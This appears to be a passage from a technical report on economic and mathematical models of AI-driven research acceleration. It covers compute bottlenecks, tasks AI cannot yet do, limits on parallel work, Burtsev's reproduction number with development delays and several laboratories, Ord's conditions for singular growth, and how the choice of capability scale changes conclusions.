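In the economic model so far, intellectual labour is the only input to research. In practice, AI researchers also need a lot of computing power, because they test ideas by training AI models. If better software does not reduce the computing power these experiments need, an economic model that leaves them out overstates the case for acceleration, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

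Economists often describe two inputs that cannot fully replace each other with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is computing power for experiments and L is intellectual labour. The weight α (alpha) sets the relative importance of computing power, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the product K^α × L^(1−α). When ρ is below zero, the inputs are poor substitutes, and a shortage of one limits the pace of research however much there is of the other.

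Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI with α at 0.5. Let K, L and Y all equal 1 today, and let ρ be −0.2. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. An unlimited number of perfect researchers could then speed up AI software progress by at most a factor of 32. The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour is a thousand times today's level, a million times today's level, or unlimited.

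| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The ceiling of 32 also depends heavily on α, the weight on computing power, although Forethought treats α as less important. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 6, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to more than 400. In this set-up, α is the percentage by which research would speed up today if laboratories had 1 per cent more computing power, so any estimate of the ceiling depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power already limits AI research.

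A ceiling on research speed also stops the acceleration. Once there is so much labour that adding more makes almost no difference, the loop through research labour disappears and the growth exponent falls back to 1 − β. Whitfill and Wu show that if ρ is below zero, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. They think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

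Even when ρ is zero and nothing limits the speed, the growth exponent can fall below one. Labour's contribution is then multiplied by its weight, 1 − α, so the exponent is 1 − β + λ(1 − α). With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and equal weights for labour and computing power, the exponent is 0.8, compared with 1.1 when labour is the only input. It stays above one only if computing power's weight is below about 0.17. It returns to the full 1.1 only if labour can readily replace computing power, meaning that ρ is above zero.

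Forethought accepts that computing power could limit an explosion but expects this to happen late. It puts ρ for AI research most likely between −0.2 and zero, higher than most estimates from other industries. Those estimates come from businesses where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter. A better researcher can get more out of the same computing power by choosing better experiments or stopping bad ones early. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, adds this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

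The most important disagreement is over whether better software reduces the compute an experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with A, no essential input stays fixed, and the growth exponent rises back to 1.1. But laboratories may need experiments at nearly the scale of their largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments, because the same improvement makes both the experiments and the largest training run more effective.

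Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, in which labour adds nothing without more of these experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate one, because the number of researchers was growing fast during the same years and could have compensated for the fall in experiments. When Whitfill and Wu estimated how well labour replaces computing power, the two looked like good substitutes if they counted all research computing, but very poor ones if they counted near-frontier experiments.

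### Tasks that AI cannot do

People can also become a bottleneck if AI still can't do some parts of research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Jones of the 1995 equation) divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and asks how much a laboratory with a fixed budget gains when its machines improve. If the machines become 1 per cent better at their tasks, research speeds up by 1 per cent times the machines' share of the budget. That share shrinks as the machines improve, because their work becomes cheaper and the laboratory spends more of its budget on people.

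Suppose machines do half of the tasks and the bottlenecks are fairly strong, as in the first row of the last table, where the ceiling was 2. Even infinitely capable machines would then make research only four times as fast. They would do their half of the work instantly, and the laboratory could put twice as many people on the other half. If machines could do 90 per cent of the tasks, research could become at most 100 times as fast. With bottlenecks this strong, extending AI to new tasks can be worth more than any improvement at the tasks it already does.

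The version of the Jones equation with L = CA does not represent this difference. Tadepalli notes that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Enough copies of a weak AI could likewise replace a strong one. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do.

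Efficiency gains and capability gains each have their own research return in this model, and both returns must exceed one for progress to accelerate by itself. Efficiency gains alone supply plenty of AI labour, but tasks that only people can do still hold back progress. Capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. In the long run, the smaller return determines the outcome. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the same bottleneck strength as before, the efficiency return is 1.2 if research output per unit of computing power rises in proportion to A. For the capability return to exceed one too, each doubling of A must remove at least a quarter of the remaining human-only tasks.

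In this model, the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If it shrinks fast enough, acceleration can sustain itself without full automation. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the weaker side. The model covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers, so any shortage of computing power for experiments would make acceleration even harder.

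### Work that has to wait for other work

A constant λ also implies that adding enough researchers can make research go arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.6, a workforce 100,000 times as large would do a year's research in about nine hours. Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers work on it. The engineers have to identify a change, make it and test it, usually several times, and each round depends on the one before.

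AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten this sequence. A million automated researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they learn. AI systems may be better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but not unlimited coordination.

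He proposes adding "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning everything that helps researchers divide their work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. Examples include simulators that let engineers run many tests at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, research labour or this technology, limits the pace of research. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research labour grows, the usual threshold still applies. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows but faster than the technology that researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

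In Trammell's model, then, a research return above one is no longer enough to produce an explosion with fixed inputs, although a return below one still rules it out. He still thinks automating research would probably cause an explosion, and he points out that the AIs doing the research could also become more intelligent and more varied in their thinking. Almost no one has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. One could measure it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

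### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if all these conditions hold, the acceleration is in AI's efficiency, or its ability to do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the *narrow* capabilities that improve algorithms from the *broad* capabilities that produce value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. An AI system could become very good at making training runs cheaper while improving much more slowly at running a business.

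There are reasons to expect such a gap. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, where a program can check its own results. Many other kinds of work have no such quick test and may depend on data that AI companies lack. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration could still include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are relatively easy to check, and the gains might later spread to other work.

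Whether broad capabilities accelerate depends on how much they improve with each gain in efficiency. If the growth exponent for efficiency is 1.1, each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 7 per cent. If the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency falls by 13 per cent over the same doubling, the growth rate of broad capabilities drops by about 7 per cent. AI research would then be speeding itself up while progress in the abilities that most people use slowed.

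## Models with delays, generations and several laboratories

In the Jones equation, a higher A immediately supplies more automated research, which immediately raises A further. In practice, a company has to test an improvement, train a model that uses it and put that model to work on research, which can take months. Two models of this feedback loop, both from 2026, include the delay. In August, Ord worked out how explosive growth can become when each round of the loop takes time. A month later, Burtsev worked out whether a small improvement grows or fades over successive rounds.

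### The reproduction number

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people that each infected person infects, and the outbreak grows when it is above one. Burtsev's equivalent for AI research is

R = χa/σ

All three terms describe what happens when AI becomes slightly better at research, say by 1 per cent. The recursive gain, *a*, is the percentage by which research would speed up if none of the gain were lost. The operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which research slows because the remaining problems are harder. "Better" means doing a fixed set of research tasks to the same standard at a lower cost. Burtsev's capability measure, *x*, is the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls, so every halving of the cost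 adds the same amount to *x*.

If *a* is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, R is 0.9 when half of the gain survives the pipeline and 1.08 when 60 per cent survives. A company could therefore raise R above one by getting better at checking and using what its AI produces, even if the AI stayed the same. People can remain part of the process if they review the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system could have low closure if its results kept failing their tests. Closure can also fall as the volume of work grows, because reviewers and test machines may not keep up.

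The full equation is

ẋ(t) = r × f(x(t)) × e^Φ(x(t − τ))

Here *r* is the baseline productivity of research (not the research return), which depends on staff, money and computing power. The function *f* falls as progress gets harder, and σ is the rate at which it falls. The last factor is the feedback, which depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, where τ (tau) is the time an improvement takes to speed up research. The slope of Φ (phi) is χa, the part of the gain that feeds back into research.

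To find the threshold, Burtsev supposes that capability gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ (xi), while progress runs at speed *v*. The lead then changes according to

dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t − τ)

The σ term shrinks the lead, because the leading laboratory reaches the harder problems sooner. The χa term widens it, because the lead from τ years ago now speeds up that laboratory's research.

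If the lead grows at a steady rate *s*, this becomes

s + vσ = vχa × e^(−sτ)

As *s* increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they are equal at only one real value of *s*. At *s* = 0, the left side is vσ and the right side is vχa. If χa is larger than σ, the two sides are equal at a positive *s* and the lead grows. If χa is smaller, they are equal at a negative *s*, and Burtsev shows that every small disturbance dies away. If χa equals σ, R is one and the lead neither grows nor shrinks.

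Neither *v* nor τ affects which of these happens. A company that doubles its research effort might double *v*, but it would then both collect feedback and run into harder problems twice as fast. More money or computing power can therefore speed up progress a great deal without changing R. Burtsev allows that extra computing power would raise R if it strengthened the gain or let more of the gain through, for example by removing a queue for experiments.

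The reproduction number includes the research return as a special case. If *x* is the logarithm of A and there is no delay, dividing the Jones equation for fully automated research by A gives

ẋ = δC^λ × e^(−βx) × e^(λx)

The factor e^(−βx) corresponds to *f*, so the hardening rate is β. The factor e^(λx) is the feedback, so χa is λ. With β and λ constant, R equals λ/β.

This case also shows why small advantages fade when R is below one. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one a month behind the other, and neither learns from the other. Without a delay, they stay a month apart. If the growth rate falls, a month's progress becomes a smaller percentage of what each laboratory has, so the leader's percentage advantage shrinks. That advantage grows if the growth rate rises.

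### How delay limits the speed

Delay does not move the threshold, but it limits how fast anything can grow above it. When research is extremely fast, nearly all the time goes on waiting for improvements to come back, and each trip round the loop multiplies the lead by R. The growth rate of the lead then approaches

ln R / τ

With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the growth rate is at most 0.81 a year, so a small advantage can double no faster than about every 0.85 years. With R at 1.05 and the same delay, each doubling would take at least seven years, so a system just above the threshold would be very hard to tell from one just below it.

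The table uses Burtsev's equation with R = 1.5, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5. It shows how long a small advantage takes to double at different speeds of progress, assuming each speed stays constant.

| Speed of AI progress | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 30 months | 42 months |
| Ten times as fast | 3 months | 14 months |
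| A hundred times as fast | 9 days | 10.6 months |
| No limit | no time at all | 10.3 months |

At roughly today's pace, shown in the first row, the delay has only a moderate effect. After a hundredfold speed-up, it accounts for nearly all of the doubling time, and a further speed-up would barely reduce that time unless the company also shortened its development cycle. A model without delay is therefore most misleading about the period after AI has taken over research, which is the period people most want to model. Burtsev notes that research might never become fast enough for the delay to dominate, because the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes could slow it down first.

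### Scenarios from 72 years to five months

Burtsev also simulates how feedback could change the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The simulation places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8 on a capability scale that starts at 0 today and cannot go above 1. Progress gets harder as capability approaches 1. The delay is half a year, and closure rises from a half towards one as capability improves. Only the recursive gain varies between scenarios. The peak values of R in the table follow from Burtsev's formula for these settings.

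| Scenario | Recursive gain | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above one | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary take-off | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback far below the threshold still has a large effect. In the smooth scaling scenario, R never exceeds 0.18, yet ASI arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. Feedback shifts the arrival of ASI much more than that of AGI because it has longer to accumulate. Two forecasters who differ by only a few years about AGI could therefore differ by decades about ASI.

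The parameters are illustrative, as Burtsev says, and the dates are not forecasts. The 24 years to AGI without feedback come from expert surveys with median dates of 2047 and 2050. No one has directly measured the recursive gain, the closure or the hardening rate. The 72-year gap also depends heavily on where Burtsev sets the threshold for ASI. If it is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same equation gives 32 years. The scenarios do show that the transition can last anywhere from months to generations within a moderate range of feedback strengths.

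Physical infrastructure can slow a rapid transition without changing R. In one variant, ASI needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the world has twice as much as AGI needs when AGI arrives, supply must still grow 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years. In the weak scenario, software alone would be ready in 12. But Cunningham and colleagues report much faster growth in AI chips, roughly 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, a 50-fold increase would take a little over three years and would not delay the weak scenario.

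### Passing one and falling back

In the weak scenario, R starts at 0.75. It rises at first because more of each gain gets through the pipeline, and it passes one when capability reaches about 0.11. By then the approaching ceiling is already making research harder, so R peaks at 1.06 and drops below one again when capability reaches about 0.30, well before AGI. The period above one still brings AGI forward by 11 years compared with no feedback, and those gains remain after the amplification stops.

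A fall of this kind is certain whenever progress becomes infinitely hard at some finite level while the recursive gain stays bounded. In Burtsev's scenarios, the hardening rate is 2/(1 − x), which rises from 2 at the start to 4 at AGI and 10 at ASI. The Jones equation has no such ceiling, so with constant exponents its R never crosses one. The fall in Burtsev's scenarios therefore follows from the assumed ceiling. A slowdown can follow strong self-improvement, but this result gives no reason to expect one at any particular point.

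Burtsev describes the ceiling as a property of a research paradigm rather than of intelligence itself, so a new type of model could raise it. If a discovery raised the ceiling from 1 to 1.5 just as capability reached 0.5 in the weak scenario, R would jump from about 0.75 to about 1.5. AI could go through several bursts of self-improvement, each starting with a breakthrough and ending as researchers use up the opportunities it created. Cunningham and colleagues' model has similar growth spurts, but each ends because AI improves one part of the system and leaves another behind.

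### Several laboratories

Laboratories learn from one another's papers, share software, hire one another's staff and sometimes use the same models. Burtsev represents these links as a matrix with one row and one column for each laboratory. Each entry measures how strongly an improvement in one laboratory feeds into later progress in another, relative to how quickly progress gets harder for the receiving laboratory. The diagonal entries are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers. The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The same calculation determines whether software and chips accelerate together in Davidson and colleagues' model.

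Two laboratories that would each have an R of 0.8 alone can have a combined R above one if improvements in each spread to the other. Without that transfer, an improvement of 1 unit in one laboratory fades to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. If each laboratory also picks up 0.4 of any improvement in the other, then after one round the first has 0.8 and the second has 0.4, which makes 1.2 in total. After two rounds they have 0.8 and 0.64, or 1.44, and after three they have 0.90 and 0.83, or 1.73. The total grows by a factor of 1.2 every round, which is each laboratory's own feedback of 0.8 plus the transfer of 0.4.

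The transfer has to go both ways. If one laboratory copies everything useful from the other but gives nothing back, the network's number stays at 0.8, because nothing that leaves the leading laboratory returns to it. When all the links are equal, adding laboratories lowers the strength each link needs to bring the network above one. Two laboratories at 0.8 need a transfer of more than 0.2 each way, while three need more than 0.1 each way between each pair. A regulator that examined companies one at a time could find each of them below the threshold and miss that the industry was above it.

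Burtsev compares three simulated networks, again with illustrative numbers. In the first, closed laboratories exchange little, and the leader has an R of exactly one on its own. In the second, an open network, every laboratory has an R below one, but the laboratories exchange a lot and put in 20 per cent less research effort than in the first. In the third, rival blocs of countries put in 20 per cent more effort, exchange ideas unevenly and wait a full year for improvements to come back.

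The rival blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.75 for the open network and 10.4 for the closed laboratories. The open network gets from AGI to ASI fastest, in 2.8 years, compared with about 4.5 for the rival blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories. In this simulation, the open network's strong exchange more than makes up for its lower effort. That result depends on how strong Burtsev made the links, so it is not evidence that openness would speed up AI more than a race would. Competition may raise spending and speed up research, but the secrecy that comes with it may weaken the links.

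### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Burtsev's threshold determines whether a small advantage grows. Ord is mainly interested in the form that growth takes. *Super-exponential* growth eventually overtakes every exponential. *Singular* growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In models built on powers of A, including Tadepalli's, all super-exponential growth is also singular, so economists have had little reason to separate the two. Ord shows that when the feedback loop takes time, growth can be super-exponential without being singular.

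Suppose that each generation of AI adds A² to its capability A, and the next generation starts from the total. The continuous version of this rule, Ȧ = A², has a growth exponent of 2. If A starts at 1, it becomes infinite at time 1. If each generation instead takes one unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Each generation improves by a larger percentage than the last, but A is still finite after each one.

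If the length of a generation is fixed, intelligence cannot become infinite in a finite time, whatever the rule for the gains. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, whether that is a month or a second. Ord finds the same result for equations with a fixed delay.

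A fixed delay therefore keeps Burtsev's model finite too, even with R above one and no ceiling, because the feedback depends only on capability from half a year earlier, which is already finite. With λ and β constant and an R of 1.5, the logarithm of A eventually multiplies by about 1.5 every half-year. This growth is doubly exponential, like the growth Kurzweil preferred, but it comes from the delay rather than from a logarithm in the equation.

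To allow for generations of different lengths, Ord writes Tₙ for the time that the *n*th trip round the loop takes, the generation time. His theorem states that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- Capability grows without limit over those generations.

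The proof has three cases. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave capability finite. If capability has a limit, more generations cannot take it past that limit. If the total time is finite and capability has no limit, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

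A loop that easily meets one condition is still not singular if it fails the other. Ord compares two loops that both start with a generation of one year. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the second, the *n*th generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 in both, then after four generations, or just over two years, it is a number with 620 digits in the first loop and about 3.1 in the second. Yet only the second loop is singular, reaching infinity after about 100 years. The first is not, because the total time its generations take, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, grows without limit.

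As with Moravec's equations, for decades the growth that never becomes infinite is far ahead of the growth that does. For anyone trying to prepare, how far AI gets in the next few years matters more than whether its growth eventually becomes infinite.

The generation time in Ord's theorem is also different from the doubling time, which analysts report much more often. In the squaring example, with one-year generations, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, then 4.3, then 2.2. It keeps falling towards zero, although the generation time stays the same and growth never reaches a singularity.

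### What a short run of data can show

Ord imagines a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would increase about 310-fold in the first year. This growth is super-exponential but not singular, because the growth rate is finite in every month.

Capability never becomes infinite in this example, though someone who estimated a growth exponent from these figures could easily think it would. Between the first two months, capability rises by 10 per cent and its growth rate doubles, which implies an exponent of about 8.3. The next pair of months gives 3.2, the pair after that 2.1, and the tenth and eleventh months 1.14. The estimate stays above one but falls towards it fast enough to prevent an infinity. A constant exponent of 8.3 would have produced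 growth of about 75 per cent in the third month, not 30 per cent.

Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future of the process, so no finite set of measurements can settle the question without an assumption about the form of the equation. Ord still treats an exponent above one as limited evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below one as limited evidence against it. He suggests also tracking how the exponent changes, how short the generation time is, and how much further that time could fall. AI companies could report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset) and the reinforcement learning that follows.

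### How short can a generation be?

The loops in AI development range in length from seconds to decades. Ord gives the example of scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, which an AI might redesign in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops are also the most limited, because an AI that only rewrites its own scaffolding is still the same model and would soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of the whole process can get arbitrarily close to zero.

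Training is probably the longest unavoidable step for software. Some current training runs take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They note that a company can reduce this delay by continuing to improve one model after pretraining instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently so that a new model reaches a given level sooner. It is unclear how far either approach can go, and they found no direct evidence on how much such slow steps would limit progress. A three-month minimum would rule out singular growth but still allow four generations a year, so progress could be very fast if each generation brought a large gain.

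If the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth is exponential at first, while human researchers drive it. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shrinks and the growth rate climbs, so growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off near an upper limit. That limit could come from silicon chips, from neural networks as a type of system, or from a lack of training data for skills that nobody has written down, rather than from intelligence itself.

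A made-up example shows how large the middle phases could be. Suppose each generation is 50 per cent more capable than the last and takes 10 per cent less time to build, starting from 12 months. If build times can keep shrinking without limit, they add up to ten years, at which point capability becomes infinite. If every generation takes at least one month, the super-exponential phase ends after about nine years, when capability has risen 17,000-fold. Capability then grows 130-fold every year, compared with 1.5-fold at the start, and after ten years it is about 650,000 times its starting level.

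Removing the infinity therefore does little to make the process safe or manageable. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration afterwards, would bring a decade of progress every year. His phases also depend on each generation bringing roughly the same percentage gain, which he finds quite plausible but does not derive from evidence. If ideas got harder to find fast enough, each generation would bring a smaller percentage gain than the last, and the fast exponential phase would slow down before AI came near any upper limit.

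### Three meanings of one

In the made-up example, every generation improves by 50 per cent, so the gain ratio is exactly one. Until the generation time reaches its minimum, the generations also get shorter, which makes the growth exponent about 1.26. Both figures are correct, and they differ because only the growth exponent takes account of time. The reproduction number differs from both because it tracks a small advantage rather than the total.

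| Quantity | Below one | Exactly one | Above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain ratio | Capability reaches a plateau, provided the ratio stays below one by a fixed margin | Every generation improves by the same percentage | The percentage improvement rises with each generation, at a pace that depends on the generation time |
| Growth exponent | Capability grows more slowly than an exponential, but without a ceiling if the exponent is constant | Capability grows exponentially | The growth rate rises with capability, and growth is singular if the exponent is constant and there is no delay |
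| Reproduction number | Small advantages fade, although total capability can still rise fast | Small advantages persist at the same size | Small advantages grow, no faster than the delay allows and only until progress becomes too hard |

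## How the choice of scale changes the answer

All three quantities are calculated from numbers that represent each AI system's capability, and there is more than one reasonable way to assign those numbers. An agreed ranking of AI systems from least to most capable would show whether a successor is better than its builder, but not whether it is 10 per cent better or whether progress is speeding up, because those depend on the size of the gaps between systems. Ord notes that the lack of an agreed ranking is well known, but that far fewer people recognise the problem with the gaps.

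### Orderings and numbers

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping from a relation such as "at least as capable as" to numbers. On an *ordinal* scale only the order counts, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 1,000 are equally good scores for three systems. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another. Percentage growth needs a ratio scale. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100% increase, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is a 36% increase.

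Ord uses chess as an example. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure called strength. Strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. The table ignores draws and follows an imaginary program that gains 400 points every decade.

| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating a player rated 2,000 | Share of games won |
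|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same games produce a straight line in Elo points, an exponential in the odds and a plateau in the share of games won. The gain ratio between the first two decades is exactly one for the odds but 0.83 for the Elo ratings. Adding 2,000 points to every rating would raise the Elo figure to 0.91 without changing any predictions. Researchers who report that chess programs have improved only linearly are therefore partly describing the Elo scale.

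Many overall scores for AI have the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and the tests' difficulty together. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, cites the objection that stretching such a scale in any way that keeps the abilities in order gives an equally valid model. Some researchers defend the usual scale because equal steps on it multiply the odds of success by equal factors. That gives the steps a meaning, as in chess ratings, but does not make them equal steps in intelligence. A bend in a graph of these scores could disappear on another scale that fits the test results just as well.

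### What rescaling does to the threshold

Some changes of scale do less damage than others. Suppose a capability measure A follows the power-law equation Ȧ = kAᵖ, and an analyst prefers to use B = Aᵇ, where *b* is any positive number. Then

Ḃ = bAᵇ⁻¹ × Ȧ = bk × A^(b − 1 + p)

Replacing A with B^(1/b) gives

Ḃ = bk × B^(1 + (p − 1)/b)

The growth exponent of B is 1 + (*p* − 1)/*b*. The change of scale divides the exponent's distance from one by *b* and multiplies the percentage growth rate by *b*. An exponent above one stays above one, and an exponent below one stays below it. Each row of the table describes the same progress.

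| Scale | Initial growth rate per year | Growth exponent | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A² | 20% | 1.05 | 100 |
| A | 10% | 1.1 | 100 |
| √A | 5% | 1.2 | 100 |
| A^0.1 | 1% | 2 | 100 |

Here, exponents of 2 and 1.05 both lead to infinity on the same day, so the exponent is a useful guide to speed only alongside the growth rate on the same scale.

The research return is more fragile, because the threshold above which progress accelerates by itself depends on the scale. Squaring the measure of technology, A, doubles the technology's growth rate but not that of the research workforce, so a return of 0.8 becomes 1.6. Progress still does not accelerate by itself, because a 1 per cent rise in A² gives only about 0.5 per cent more automated research, which raises the threshold to 2. The threshold is one only if doubling the measure also doubles the amount of research that AI can do.

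Taking a logarithm changes the picture more than taking a power. If A grows exponentially, log A rises by the same amount every year. Its graph is a straight line and its growth exponent is zero. More generally, if B is the natural logarithm of A, the power-law equation becomes

Ḃ = k × e^((p − 1)B)

Growth measured in B = log A no longer follows a power law. The elasticity of Ḃ with respect to B is (*p* − 1)B, which changes as B rises. Suppose A starts at 1, grows at first by 10 per cent a year and has an exponent of 1.1. An analyst who tracks log A instead of A will find an exponent below one until A has risen about 22,000-fold, which takes 63 of the 100 years before A reaches infinity. That result is correct, but one is the wrong threshold for log A. A's percentage growth rate rises whenever the yearly gain in log A rises, so the threshold on the logarithmic scale is zero. Anyone who reports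 a value "above one" therefore has to state the scale.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord points out that most changes of scale do not affect whether growth is singular, meaning that the measure becomes infinite at a finite date. He calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A, A² and log A are all similar, so if one of them becomes infinite at a finite date, the others do too, on the same date.

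Whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale. If A grows doubly exponentially, log A grows only exponentially. Conversely, if A rises in a straight line, eᴬ grows exponentially, and taking the exponential again makes the growth super-exponential. Any measure that rises steadily without limit can therefore look super-exponential on some scale.

Rising growth rates are easy to see in data, but the rise may come from the choice of scale. Singular growth remains singular when the scale changes, but no finite run of data can establish it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using generation times, which they can measure in months without scoring capability.

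Ord's result also has an exception. Two measures are not similar if one can rise forever while the other has a maximum. Engineers often use the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 1,000 hours of work, and its developers reduce the number of errors by 10 every year.

| Year | Errors per 1,000 hours | Mean time between failures | Chance of an error-free hour |
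|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 hours | 90.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 20 hours | 95.1% |
| 9 | 10 | 100 hours | 99.0% |
| 9.9 | 1 | 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures has a growth exponent of exactly 2 throughout and becomes infinite after ten years. Yet the developers removed errors at a constant pace, and in year ten the system simply stops making them. Ord compares this to the *coordinate singularity* in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. The equations contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

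METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It is similar to the mean time between failures. If errors come at a constant rate, the time horizon is 0.69 times the mean time between failures, so both become infinite at the same point. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer task in the test. The model might still be poor at learning new things on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

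Perfect reliability would still matter a lot, since a model that never failed on month-long projects could do a large share of AI research. But time horizons can grow faster than exponentially just because errors are disappearing at a steady pace, even if AI does nothing to speed up research, so this growth is weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

### Breadth or skill at learning

Before choosing a scale, researchers have to decide what to score. One option is success across as wide a range of tasks as possible. Legg and Hutter proposed the purest form of this score in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. It adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. They cap the reward available in each environment, so the total has a maximum, and even the most extreme intelligence explosion would look like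 a curve levelling off on this scale.

Nobody can run that test, so in practice researchers combine a limited number of benchmarks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that scales for different domains have no common unit. One cannot add the number of digits someone can remember to their skill at monitoring their own thinking. Any average has to assume how many points on one scale equal a point on another, and a different assumption can give a different growth rate. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, proposes that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score is supposed to mean.

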